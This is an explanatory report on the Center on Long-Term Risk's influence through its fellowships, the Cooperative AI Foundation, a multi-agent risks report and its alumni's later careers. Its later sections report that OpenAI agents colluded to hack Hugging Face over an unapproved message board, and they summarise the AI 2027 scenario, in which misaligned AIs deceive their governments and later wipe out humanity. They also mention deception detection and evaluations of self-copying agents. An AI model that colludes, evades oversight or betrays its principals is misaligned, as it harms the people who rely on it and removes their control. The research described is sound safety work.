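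CLR supplied people to CAIF more directly. Three of its staff formed the transition team that set up the foundation, and Hammond later joined them. CLR also planned to find a long-term arrangement for running CAIF's operations in 2022, and hoped that its research on the basic concepts of cooperative AI would help the foundation develop benchmarks. At this stage, CLR people were involved in the advice that led to CAIF's funding, in spending that funding, and in some of the research it was meant to support.

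CAIF's founding is therefore good evidence that CLR influenced an institution, but weaker evidence that outsiders had adopted its concern. The funder still supports both organizations. CAIF now credits its $15 million to Macroscopic Ventures, which also funds CLR, while the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2023) lists the source as Polaris, formerly CERR. Both are apparently later names for the same funder. If CAIF had remained a place where CLR's former colleagues spent money from CLR's main backer, it would have done little to spread ideas.

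### Hammond and Ward before and after the fellowship

CLR's 2021 review correctly describes Hammond as a doctoral student at Oxford, although CLR's fellowship page says that he returned to a doctorate at the "University of London". The University of Oxford's *Lewis Hammond* page lists him in its computer science department, and "DPhil", the name CLR uses for his degree, is Oxford's term for a doctorate.

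The Oxford page also lists his bachelor's degree in mathematics and philosophy from Warwick and his master's in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh. His research areas include computational game theory and the logic of strategic reasoning, which are close to CLR's work on bargaining. With this background, he might well have published about interactions between AI systems without visiting CLR. His later publications are therefore weak evidence that the fellowship changed what he studied, as with the student in the earlier example who had an 80% chance of publishing anyway.

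His job at CAIF is stronger evidence than the publications that the fellowship was decisive. CAIF was a new foundation with a tiny team, and most doctoral students in his field would never have worked for it. If he had a 10% chance of joining without the fellowship, his joining would raise the odds that the fellowship was decisive by a factor of up to 10, compared with at most 1.25 for the publications. The 10% figure is only an illustration, and he may have had other routes to the job. Oxford also lists him as an affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, both of which had ties to people in cooperative AI. Still, he spent the summer at CLR and joined a team of CLR staff in the same year, which suggests that he at least met them through the fellowship.

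The Foresight Institute's *Lewis Hammond* profile describes Hammond as the foundation's acting executive director, a role he held while still a student. He later became the foundation's research director. His stated motives are broader than CLR's. On the Future of Life Institute's *Lewis Hammond* page, he writes that he cares most about having the greatest possible positive impact on humanity "and life more generally", including future generations, and that AI systems more capable than humans may pose an existential risk. These views are compatible with concern about s-risks, but most people in AI safety could say the same.

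Francis Rhys Ward, whose doctorate was in Safe and Trusted AI at Imperial College London, was in the same cohort as Hammond. Ward said that the fellowship had helped him grow as a researcher and connected him more closely with the effective altruism and AI safety communities. He did not mention s-risks or AI conflict. CLR gave both men time and contacts, but only Hammond moved to an institution that CLR had helped to create. An academic career after the fellowship is weak evidence that the fellowship influenced someone, unless their subject or workplace also changed.

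### The multi-agent risks report

The most substantial product of Hammond's move is a long report on what could go wrong when many AI systems interact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures into three kinds according to what the systems are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate:

- miscoordination, when systems with the same goal fail to work together;
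- conflict, when systems with different but overlapping goals fail to cooperate;
- collusion, when systems cooperate although people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues ran an experiment with two language models, one trained on American rules to pull over to the right for an ambulance and the other on Indian rules to pull over to the left. Both had the same goal of letting the ambulance through, but together they blocked it in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training did so in only 2.

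The report uses some words differently from CLR. Jesse Clifton, who led CLR's research on the causes of conflict, would call it miscoordination when two systems each demand 7 of the 10 units. The report calls this conflict because the two systems want different outcomes. Hammond and colleagues define conflict in such situations as any outcome that could be improved for one party without making another worse off. This definition includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing.

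Many of their examples are accordingly less dramatic than CLR's. An AI assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. In a 2024 test of 15 language models, groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In another study, five language models directed eight imaginary countries, and all five showed some escalation even when peaceful options were available. The models in these studies are now old, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

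CLR's central worry appears most clearly in Hammond and colleagues' discussion of coercion and commitment. The ability to make credible promises helps systems cooperate, but it may also let them make credible threats. Ransomware, for instance, works better if the attacker can guarantee that victims will get their data back after paying. Automated threats also remove the person who might have stopped a mistake, such as a false alarm on a nuclear submarine. Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting the commitments that AI systems can make, keeping humans involved, and using the transparency of AI systems to build trust.

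Several other suggestions come from work described earlier. Hammond and colleagues cite the normative disagreement paper when they discuss incompatible demands and when they warn that an AI negotiator trained against too few kinds of opponent could become dangerously overconfident. They also mention safe Pareto improvements and suggest changing training data or methods to make AI systems less vengeful. CLR later studied a similar idea in language models.

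### How many of the authors came from CLR?

The report has 44 authors. Seven had some link to CLR, although in two cases the link was only money:

| Author | Link to CLR | Role in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis Hammond | 2021 fellow | led the report and its section on collusion |
| Euan McLean | 2021 fellow | helped edit the report |
| Jesse Clifton | CLR researcher | co-led the section on conflict |
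| Caspar Oesterheld | former staff member and later grantee | co-led the section on commitment and trust |
| Vojtěch Kovařík | trial period in 2021 | co-led the section on commitment and trust |
| Michael Wellman | CLR Fund grant for research under him in 2021 | led the section on information asymmetries |
| Vincent Conitzer | lab funded by CERR, partly on CLR's advice | advised on four sections |

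Five of the 44 (11%) had worked or trained at CLR, and only two (5%) had been fellows. But they had more influence than their number suggests, because they led or co-led the sections closest to CLR's interests. Private information and the inability to make binding promises are two of the three causes of conflict in Clifton's earlier analysis. In the report, Wellman led the section on private information, and Oesterheld and Kovařík co-led the one on binding promises. Clifton, who is listed under both CLR and CAIF, worked on the section about conflict. Kovařík did his part mainly at Carnegie Mellon, the home of Conitzer's lab.

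This also makes the citations less impressive. When a report co-written by Clifton, Oesterheld and Conitzer cites their earlier papers, the citations don't show that anyone new found those papers useful. The other 37 authors are more informative. Clifton's co-leaders on conflict were Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, and contributors came from Anthropic, Apollo Research and several universities. Many had studied cooperation for years. Leibo, for example, had published on social dilemmas between learning agents in 2017, well before CLR's research agenda. CLR's people joined an existing field and added their own emphasis on threats and bargaining.

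Hammond and colleagues also argue that aligning AI systems with their users is not enough, because even well-aligned systems can produce disastrous outcomes together. CLR had said much the same in 2021. Hammond and colleagues cite five works for this claim in their discussion of AI safety. Two have authors with a CLR link, one by Conitzer and Oesterheld and the other co-written by Hammond. But two of the remaining three date from 2019 and 2020, so the field would probably have reached this conclusion without CLR.

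The report leaves out CLR's main reason for caring about conflict, which is the risk of suffering. Its ethics chapter covers unequal access to AI agents, bias, privacy, misinformation and responsibility, but not suffering. The authors explain that they preferred real events and experiments to speculation where possible, so the omission may reflect the report's purpose more than their private priorities. A reader who took up AI conflict because of the report would still have no particular reason to work on s-risks.

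### The Cooperative AI Foundation in 2026

CAIF has since become less dependent on CLR people. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced the foundation's first chief executive in September. Hammond remains research director. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, one of the advisers on the 2025 report, chairs the board of trustees, and Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind has joined the board. Chandler Smith, a research analyst at CAIF, came through MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, according to the Foresight Institute's *Chandler Smith* profile.

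CAIF's funding priorities still leave plenty of room for work on conflict. According to a copy of the 2025 call on Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, CAIF gave the highest priority to understanding and evaluating the cooperation-relevant capabilities and propensities of AI systems. It was much less likely to give high marks to work on agents with identical goals, and would generally not consider work on aligning one AI system with one person. These rules favor work on situations with mixed motives, where bargaining can fail. The round also covered networks of agents, private information and security, so a grantee could meet CAIF's criteria without studying threats or bargaining.

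The foundation also has money from outside its original funder. Its partners in a $10 million funding call include Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency. One topic in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* is how to monitor large populations of AI agents and limit their collective harm. This is further from CLR's original concern than bargaining between two powerful systems is.

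CAIF now also trains researchers. The next cohort of its PhD fellowship has 14 people, as many as CLR took in its two 2021 cohorts combined. If some of them go on to study threats or failed bargaining, an institution CLR helped to start would have spread the subject to people who never worked at CLR.

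## Smaller budgets, introductory courses and other training routes after 2021

While the Cooperative AI Foundation was getting started, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was running short of money. In late 2022 it cut its planned budget for the next year by 30%, and its staff took voluntary pay cuts. The summer research fellowship changed little, with nine fellows in 2022 and ten in each of the next two years. Introductory courses, retreats and CLR's other ways of bringing people into the field depended on a small community-building staff and did less well.

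### Nine or ten fellows a year

The 2022 fellows were Alan Chan, James Faville, Sylvester Kollin, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Nisan Stiennon, Mia Taylor, David Udell, Hjalmar Wijk and Quratul Zainab. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists them in the notes to its 2022 review, along with their survey results. Their average score was 9.5 out of 10 for whether they would recommend the program to a friend.

Little of what CLR reported about these nine people relates to AI conflict. Kollin published two posts on decision theory, and Udell later worked on shard theory, an account of how training gives people and AI systems their values. Taylor came closest by joining the CLR group that studied the causes of conflict. Chan was later the second author of the 2025 report on multi-agent risks that Lewis Hammond led. Including Chan, three of its 44 authors were former fellows and eight had some link to CLR. The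 earlier counts of two and seven did not include him.

Competition for places grew quickly. Dashes mark unknown figures.

| Year | Applications | Offers | Fellows | Advertised length | Advertised monthly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | 10 | 9 | nine weeks | – |
| 2023 | 174 | 13 | 10 | eight weeks | £1,800 to £4,000 |
| 2024 | – | – | 10 | eight weeks | £4,000 |

*Apply to CLR as a researcher or summer research fellow!* (Chi, 2022) advertised a nine-week fellowship in which each fellow would have a CLR researcher as a mentor. CLR made offers to 16% of applicants in the first year, 12% in 2022 and 7% in 2023.

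CLR has published much less about the 2023 and 2024 cohorts. Clifton (2023) reported ten fellows without naming them, and the trustees did the same in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023, 2024). The reported sizes fit the 65 participants on CLR's *Team* page if the seven cohorts had ten, fourteen, nine, ten, ten, four and eight members. CLR's reviews and accounts do not include these two cohorts' first jobs after the fellowship, whereas the 2022 review included them for some fellows.

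Applicants for the 2024 fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) spent two or three hours on a form. Those who advanced wrote a research proposal of up to two pages and a list of other ideas. CLR expected this stage to take up to 12 hours and paid £350 for it. Interviews followed. As in 2023, selection depended heavily on whether a mentor wanted to supervise the applicant's research.

CLR probably rejected some strong applicants only because no mentor shared their interests. Comparing them with fellows would be a good way to measure the fellowship's influence. CLR rejected 161 people in 2023 alone, so it should have enough applications to try this.

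Five of CLR's eight mentors for 2024 had been fellows in the program: Anthony DiGiovanni, Julian Stastny, Tristan Cook, Nicolas Macé and Taylor.

The mentors' topics were closer to AI conflict than the 2022 fellows' known projects were. Taylor and Jesse Clifton wanted to supervise tests of whether a language model has beliefs, preferences or abilities that make it more likely to engage in conflict. Stastny was interested in "model organisms", here meaning models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait to see whether a test detects it. Cook offered strategy questions, such as how a pause in AI development would affect the chance that several powerful AI systems emerge instead of one.

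A mentor's list does not show what the fellows did. Neil Crawford's essay on whether to expect the future to be good began as a fellowship project, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed it among its research for 2024. By 2025, CLR was recruiting specifically for "s-risk motivated empirical AI safety research", according to its *Summer Research Fellowship 2025* (2025).

### What the shortfall changed

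The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) attributed the shortfall to "recent events" and did not elaborate. After the budget cut and other savings, it had enough money to last six months. It then asked donors for at least $750,000, which would extend this to nine months. With $2.17 million it could last a year and reverse some of the cuts, and with $3.18 million it could last 15 months and hire a few more people.

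At the end of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had about £805,000 in the bank and owed about £108,000, according to its *Annual report and financial statements* (2022). CLR put three months' spending at about £430,000, so the cash left after paying its debts would have lasted just under five months at the 2022 rate.

The uncertainty affected the fellowship the next spring, when the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) could not say in its call for applicants whether it would take three fellows or ten, or pay them £1,800 a month or £4,000. At the lower rate, a fellow would have earned about £3,300 for eight weeks in London. CLR took ten fellows, the most it had planned for.

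The money did arrive, and CLR ended 2023 with a surplus of £1.04 million, on income of £3.04 million and spending of about £2 million. By then the uncertainty had delayed hiring. CLR's community-building staff left during the year, and it could not immediately replace them. Clifton described progress on community building as slow. A new community manager, Winston Oswald-Drummond, had only just started when the year's review came out. CLR had also hoped to hold a second retreat in 2023, but neither the review nor the accounts mention one.

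Community work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) shrank again towards the end of 2024. Lack of money does not explain this, since CLR finished the year with a deficit of only £45,000 and unrestricted reserves of just over £2.5 million. The trustees blamed changes of leadership and strategy and the end of some temporary contracts. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR says that it kept the essential programs going in 2025 but gave broader community building a lower priority. The funding shortfall probably had most of its effect in 2023, with staff turnover accounting for the later decline.

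### Courses for beginners

CLR's introductory courses require much less commitment than a summer in London. In 2021 it ran two seminars with about fifteen people each. It then ran four "S-risk Intro Fellowships": two in February and March 2022 with seven people each, one in 2023 with 24, and one in early 2024 with 23. Despite the name, these were online discussion groups. In 2024 participants met over six weeks to discuss background reading on CLR's research topics.

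On average, the 2022 participants rated their overall satisfaction at 8 out of 10 and their likelihood of recommending the course to a friend at 8.6. They gave it 7.7 when comparing it with an ideal introductory fellowship. These are good scores, but nobody asked whether the course had changed participants' plans.

CLR also did not report how many of them went on to the summer fellowship. The course cannot have been the main source of applicants, though. CLR received 174 applications for the 2023 fellowship, and only 24 people took that year's course, so they made up at most 14% of the applicants. The only visible link between the two programs is that Faville, a 2022 fellow, later became the contact for CLR's introductory teaching.

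In late 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) split the course in two. *Announcing the CLR Foundations Course and CLR S-Risk Seminars* describes a short course for newcomers, followed by more technical seminars for people who had taken it or already had equivalent knowledge. The Foundations Course was for people who had spent less than ten hours talking with CLR about s-risks and were seriously considering a career in CLR's priority areas. It was also open to people already working in AI governance or alignment who wanted to reduce s-risks through their current jobs.

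The first course had four weekly sessions between 9 December 2024 and mid-January 2025, with a two-week break over Christmas, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Winter 2024 CLR Foundations Course* (2024). It covered safety in systems of many AI agents, AI governance, the risk from malevolent or fanatical people, epistemology and broad strategy questions. CLR did not require the course for its summer fellowship, but recommended it to people who were interested in the fellowship so that they would need less time to get started. The recommendation makes sense because some earlier fellows had needed more than a month to settle on a main project.

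The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) may never have held its seminars. When it wrote the page *CLR S-Risk Seminars*, it was still choosing between weekly meetings and an intensive course of several days, and its 2025 review does not mention any seminars. CLR also intended to repeat the Foundations Course, according to its *2025 Plans*. But its review for that year covers only the first course, and CLR says on its *CLR Foundations Course* page that it has no near-term plans for another.

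A successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fundamentals Program* (2026), is due to run from 20 November to 21 December 2026. It will take about five hours a week, and its syllabus adds model personas and safe Pareto improvements. CLR recommends it to future fellows and to applicants for its Research Affiliates Program. People interested only in safe Pareto improvements can take a separate course on them.

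The Center for Reducing Suffering has its own S-risk Introductory Fellowship. CLR has recommended it since at least 2024 to people who want to learn about s-risks beyond CLR's priorities. The fellowship gives a broad overview of s-risks and the reasons for prioritizing them, whereas CLR's course mostly examines a few specific risks. CLR therefore considered the two complementary, but would not let people who had taken only the fellowship go straight to its advanced seminars.

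CLR's descriptions of the other center's fellowship do not give its dates, the number of participants or what they did afterwards. The program is therefore evidence that newcomers have had another way into the subject, but not that it led anyone to a job.

### Grants for study and research

The CLR Fund supports people who need time or tuition money more than a place in a program. CLR listed ten grants for 2022, none of them to that summer's fellows. One topped up Johannes Treutlein's scholarship for a master's degree in Toronto, another paid for Tim Chan to take a master's in computer science after studying another subject, and a third covered Miranda Zhang's living expenses while she explored career options.

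The other seven grants paid for research, or for time to do it, on varied subjects. Nandi Schoots studied why neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, Gary O'Brien studied the long-term suffering of wild animals, and Asher Soryl worked partly on the ethics of spreading life to other planets. Only Samuel Martin's project was directly about AI conflict. He asked whether work to reduce such conflict is redundant if others are already working on alignment.

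The trustees of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) counted nine recommended grants between July 2021 and December 2022, although CLR listed ten for 2022 alone. The trustees put the total at $304,350, an average of about $34,000 per grant. CLR made or recommended seven more grants in 2023, worth about £95,000, and seven in 2024, worth about £139,000. One of the 2024 grants paid for a former summer fellow to complete a master's degree.

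Sauerberg was a fellow who received a grant to continue his work on conflict. In September 2023 he was given $15,277 to spend less time teaching and more on research, according to a copy of the fund's records on Granted AI. He studied how cryptographic commitments, which bind a party to a choice that others can verify later, could make safe Pareto improvements possible. Clifton names him among the researchers outside CLR who worked with its staff on surrogate goals that year.

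They looked for ways to make surrogate goals credible to an opponent, for instance by monitoring the computing power an AI system uses. They also wanted to know when this work would make a difference, because AI systems might adopt surrogate goals without help. Sauerberg was still working on AI conflict a year after his fellowship, though he was not on CLR's staff. CLR funded this work and its researchers collaborated on it, so it is better evidence that he continued with the subject than that he passed it on to others.

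### Mentoring in other programs

CLR researchers could reach a different group of people by mentoring in general AI safety programs such as MATS, which Chandler Smith attended before joining the Cooperative AI Foundation. CLR's reviews for 2022, 2023 and 2025 do not mention MATS or any mentoring in outside programs, although individual researchers may have done some. For 2026, CLR planned to join "mentorship programs", which it did not name, to find collaborators for its work on model personas.

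The evidence that outsiders mentored at CLR is clearer. Daniel Kokotajlo continued to mentor summer fellows after he left for OpenAI in 2022, and Caspar Oesterheld was on the 2024 list of mentors. This gave fellows contacts at an AI company and a university, but it did not introduce CLR's ideas to people who had never applied there.

In 2023 CLR and outside collaborators developed Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy designed for research on cooperative AI, and used it to test several language models. The paper's six authors were Clifton, Hammond, Alan Chan, Gabriel Mukobi, Hannah Erlebach and Niklas Lauffer. Through the project, two former fellows worked with people outside CLR.

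### A retreat, 150 conversations and "modest" growth

CLR's most highly rated event of the period was an October 2022 retreat for 33 people, meant to help people in the field exchange ideas. The average rating of 8.1 mentioned earlier is a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high ratings. For example, the ordinary average of 2 and 32 is 17, but their geometric mean is 8. Despite the high rating, participants gave an average chance of only 76% that they would want to come to a similar event the next year.

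In the same year, staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had calls or meetings with more than 150 people interested in reducing s-risks. Some wanted career advice, and some visited the office. CLR thought "perhaps five to ten" of them could become very valuable members of its community. It described the community's growth as "modest", as it had the year before.

CLR gave as one reason its caution about discussing s-risks, which limits how it can reach new people. It expected growth to stagnate without broader outreach, at least within the effective altruism movement. In 2025 it narrowed its approach and planned to hire a community coordinator to focus on people with connections to AI labs and on finding promising researchers.

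The estimate of five to ten people is more informative than the satisfaction scores because it concerns what people might contribute rather than whether they enjoyed themselves. It is still a forecast, and CLR has not reported how many of these people went on to work on s-risks. Even if all ten did, a year of conversations would have produced about as many committed people as there were fellows that summer. CLR did not say whether its count of 150 included the fellows, so the two groups may overlap.

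## Former fellows and staff at AI laboratories, evaluators and other safety organizations

By 2026 several former fellows of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held research posts at other organizations. Hjalmar Wijk was chief scientist at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Alan Chan was studying AI agents at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). CLR's own community was growing slowly, so former fellows like these were its best chance of influencing the wider field. Most of their published work is about problems other than conflict, although some of it could help AI systems avoid conflict.

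### Twenty careers

The table below covers 20 of the 65 people (31%) in the seven cohorts up to 2026. Fellows who left for unrelated work are less likely to appear, so this is not a random sample. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) describes the next steps of seven former fellows on its fellowship page, and five of them went on to a CLR job or grant.

A dash means the information is unknown, and a year in brackets is one in which the person is known to have held the post. In the last column, "partly" means work on how AI systems interact that is not mainly about threats or failed bargaining.

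| Fellow | Year | Fellowship project | Next step | Latest known post | Later public work on AI conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Aird | 2020 | malevolent people, among other topics | Rethink Priorities | senior research manager, Rethink Priorities (2022) | no |
| Emery Cooper | 2020 | – | CLR | research lead, CLR (2022) | partly |
| Anthony DiGiovanni | 2020 | – | CLR Fund grant | leads part of CLR's research | yes |
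| Jia Yuan Loke | 2020 | industry self-governance | CLR | – | – |
| Alex Lyzhov | 2020 | – | CLR | – | yes |
| Julian Stastny | 2020 | fairness in AI bargaining | CLR | Redwood Research | yes |
| Tristan Cook | 2021 | expanding alien civilizations | CLR | managing director, CLR | no |
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso | 2021 | – | Redwood Research | independent researcher | partly |
| Lewis Hammond | 2021 | – | Cooperative AI Foundation, alongside a doctorate | research director, Cooperative AI Foundation | yes |
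| Julia Karbing | 2021 | – | community building and a CLR Fund grant | – | – |
| Megan Kinniment | 2021 | – | CLR Fund grant | METR | no |
| Nicolas Macé | 2021 | – | CLR | CLR (2024) | yes |
| Francis Rhys Ward | 2021 | – | doctorate at Imperial College London | – | – |
| Alan Chan | 2022 | – | doctorate at Mila | GovAI | partly |
| James Faville | 2022 | – | – | contact for CLR's introductory teaching | – |
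| Nathaniel Sauerberg | 2022 | – | – | research on a CLR Fund grant (2023) | yes |
| Mia Taylor | 2022 | – | CLR | research director, CLR (2025) | – |
| Hjalmar Wijk | 2022 | – | Alignment Research Center | chief scientist, METR | partly |
| Niels Warncke | – | – | CLR | leads CLR's empirical research | no |
| Daniel Tan | 2025 | model personas | CLR | CLR, alongside a doctorate | no |

Twelve of the 20 (60%) first took a CLR job or grant. Seven (35%) were last known to be working outside CLR, counting Garriga-Alonso, who works independently.

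Six of the 20 (30%) have worked publicly on AI conflict since their fellowship. DiGiovanni, Lyzhov, Stastny and Macé did so at CLR, Sauerberg had a CLR grant, and Hammond works for a foundation that CLR staff helped set up. None of the six clearly took the subject to an employer with no connection to CLR. Stastny comes closest, because he later studied a related kind of bargaining at Redwood Research.

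The 2021 and 2022 cohorts are more representative because CLR's annual reviews named every fellow in them. At least five of these 23 fellows (22%) later worked for AI safety or governance organizations other than CLR: Garriga-Alonso, Hammond, Kinniment, Chan and Wijk. The share may be higher, because the table has no information on 11 of the fellows.

### Measuring single systems at METR

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Wijk joined after his fellowship. According to METR's *Hjalmar Wijk* page, he works on threat modeling, which means identifying the abilities that could make an AI system catastrophically dangerous and so need testing. He gave up a doctorate at Oxford to take the job. Kinniment leads the creation of new benchmarks, according to METR's *Megan Kinniment* page.

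Kinniment was the lead author of *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an early test of whether an AI agent could keep running without human help, which would require it to acquire resources, copy itself to new machines and adapt to obstacles. Four agents attempted twelve tasks related to these abilities and completed only the easiest.

Wijk's best-known paper is *RE-Bench* (2025), which has 22 authors, including Kinniment. It compares AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended AI research problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. Each problem comes with a starting solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution, which scores 1. Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

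With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts. These agents used models from 2024, so the comparison is out of date. Researchers still cite the benchmark in work on AI systems that do research, such as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

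Both papers measure the abilities of single systems. An agent working on RE-Bench has no rival and nobody to bargain with. In its 2022 review, CLR also hoped to develop evaluations that would show when language models had the abilities needed for catastrophic conflict. Such a test might measure whether a model can make a credible threat. METR's work instead helps answer the earlier question of how soon AI systems will be powerful enough for their conflicts to be catastrophic.

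Wijk has looked at interactions between AI systems at least once. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the company Hugging Face. This was collusion under the definition in Hammond's 2025 report on multi-agent risks, since the agents cooperated in a way that their developer did not want.

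Neither career can be credited to CLR alone, because Kinniment and Wijk had both spent time at the Future of Humanity Institute, where people also thought about catastrophic risks from AI. On her page (*Megan Kinniment*) for MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, Kinniment writes that she wants to provide good evidence for tracking AI development and risk, an aim someone could share without being interested in suffering or bargaining.

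### Garriga-Alonso's return to conflict

Adrià Garriga-Alonso spent several years on interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. He worked first at Redwood Research and then at FAR.AI, both AI safety nonprofits. One of his main projects at FAR.AI was about a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a single wrong push can make the level impossible to solve.

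According to FAR.AI's profile, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, the network forms an internal plan that affects what it does, and researchers can use this plan to predict its moves about 50 steps ahead. It also learned to pace in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, even though it lost points for taking longer.

This research is about one network playing alone. Garriga-Alonso also worked on a version of Among Us, a party game in which a few players secretly try to eliminate the others. The game involves several AI systems with opposed goals, but the aim was to measure and detect deception by language models, and the players had no agreement to reach.

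He has since left FAR.AI, and his interests have moved closer to CLR's. On his MATS page, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, he writes that alignment is basically solved for current models. The remaining problems, in his view, are "good old human conflict" between groups of people and their AI systems, and the risk that future models will be harder to align. He proposes tools to help parties bargain when they have little reason to trust each other.

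One of these tools would let an AI system read another system's thoughts. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, and earlier research suggests that a model can describe some of its own lists in words. Two models use different numbers for the same idea, so Garriga-Alonso suggests training a simple conversion between them. One system could then check whether the other was lying during a game of Among Us. The other system would have a reason to disguise its thoughts, and he wants to know whether it could do so reliably if researchers kept retraining the conversion.

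His other proposal is a way to check what a data center has computed. If two companies agreed to run only models that outsiders had inspected, an inspector could rerun a sample of each company's work and compare the outputs. At present these can differ even if nobody has cheated, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. Garriga-Alonso thinks that software could always add in the same order and still run at about 80% of the speed of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Any mismatch would then be evidence that something was wrong.

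These tools address two of the causes of conflict that Jesse Clifton identifies, private information and the inability to make binding promises. They also resemble CLR's 2023 work on monitoring computing power. But Garriga-Alonso does not mention CLR on either page, and he says he changed direction because of progress on alignment.

That reason is open to doubt. In his essay *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he argues that it is hard to make models dishonest by prompting alone and that each release seems to exploit flaws in its scoring less often. He also responds to the objection that current systems behave well only because they are too weak to take over, saying that their written reasoning shows no sign of such plans. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to be less confident, since OpenAI's agents used a message board that nobody had approved. If alignment is still unsolved,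 his tools would be useful, but conflict would not be the main remaining problem.

The essay also lists two s-risks, animal suffering and the welfare of digital minds, among the things to work on next. Conflict between AI systems is not on the list, and Garriga-Alonso does not present it as a source of suffering in either place. He shares both of CLR's concerns, but apparently for separate reasons.

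### Identifiers for AI agents

Alan Chan was doing a doctorate in machine learning at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, when he became a fellow. According to GovAI's *Alan Chan* page, he now focuses on infrastructure for managing how AI agents interact with the world. An AI agent is a system that can act for its user, such as by making a payment or contacting another company.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier. Two people talking to the same model would be talking to two copies with separate IDs. Anyone considering dealing with a copy could look up information about it, much as an airline can look up both the history of a particular Boeing 747 and facts that apply to every 747.

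*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a related paper on which Chan worked, calls this information an "agent card". It suggests that people may need to make identifiers visible to other agents to spot multi-agent risks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and his co-authors, adds that an agent's counterparties might ask for certification before dealing with it, and that IDs would help trace the agent responsible for an incident.

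IDs could help agents keep their promises. Suppose an agent can gain 4 units by breaking an agreement, but would lose 10 units of future business if later partners found out. The agent gains on average by cheating if the chance of discovery is below 40%. If it is anonymous and that chance is 20%, its expected loss is 2 units, which leaves a net gain of 2. If an ID raises the chance to 90%, the expected loss is 9 units, which leaves a net loss of 5.

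IDs would do less for the two systems that both demand 7 of the 10 units. If one system could use its ID to prove it had already committed to demanding 7, the other would do better to ask for 3 than to fight and end at −2. This avoids a clash but rewards whoever commits first, so each system has a reason to commit before it knows much about the other. If both commit at the same time, both end at −2. Daniel Kokotajlo warned about this kind of race in 2019, before he joined CLR.

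*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. Targeting is more relevant to CLR's concerns, because someone who wants to make threats must first find a suitable victim.

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan describes ways for users to let agents make payments safely and for websites to block agents that do not identify themselves. He thinks private companies are well placed to provide most of these systems, although governments may still have important roles.

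Chan seems to have stayed in contact with people he could have met through CLR. He was the second author of Hammond's report on multi-agent risks, and one of his co-authors on *IDs for AI Systems* was, like Hammond, at Oxford and the Cooperative AI Foundation. But the recent projects Chan lists on *Alan Chan* also cover how far companies have automated AI research and whether models follow their published specifications. Interest in AI agents has grown rapidly as companies have started to sell them, so he might well have worked on them without the fellowship.

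### Kokotajlo, OpenAI and "AI 2027"

None of the 20 fellows in the table was last known to be working at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. CLR's best-documented links to the laboratories are through former staff, grant recipients and co-authors.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the most prominent of these people, left CLR for OpenAI's governance team in 2022 to continue his forecasting. In CLR's review that year, he called AI cooperation and s-risk reduction high priorities on almost any ethical view, and said that the best thinking about them happened at CLR. He was also planning a retreat for early 2023 on evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that people should cooperate with distant agents who reason as they do, because their own choice is evidence of what those agents will choose.

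Nothing he published while at OpenAI shows that his views on s-risks influenced his colleagues, though they may have. He left in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He then founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Both of its endings involve bargaining between a powerful American AI system and a Chinese rival.

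In the first ending, the leading American company carries on despite signs that its system is misaligned. The American and Chinese systems help arrange a peace treaty between their governments, which agree to hand enforcement to a new system that the two AIs design together. The people involved think the new system will serve both countries, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals and later wipes out humanity.

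In the second ending, the American company slows down and builds a system that stays loyal to the people in charge of it. The Chinese system is still misaligned and betrays its government in return for a share of the resources in space.

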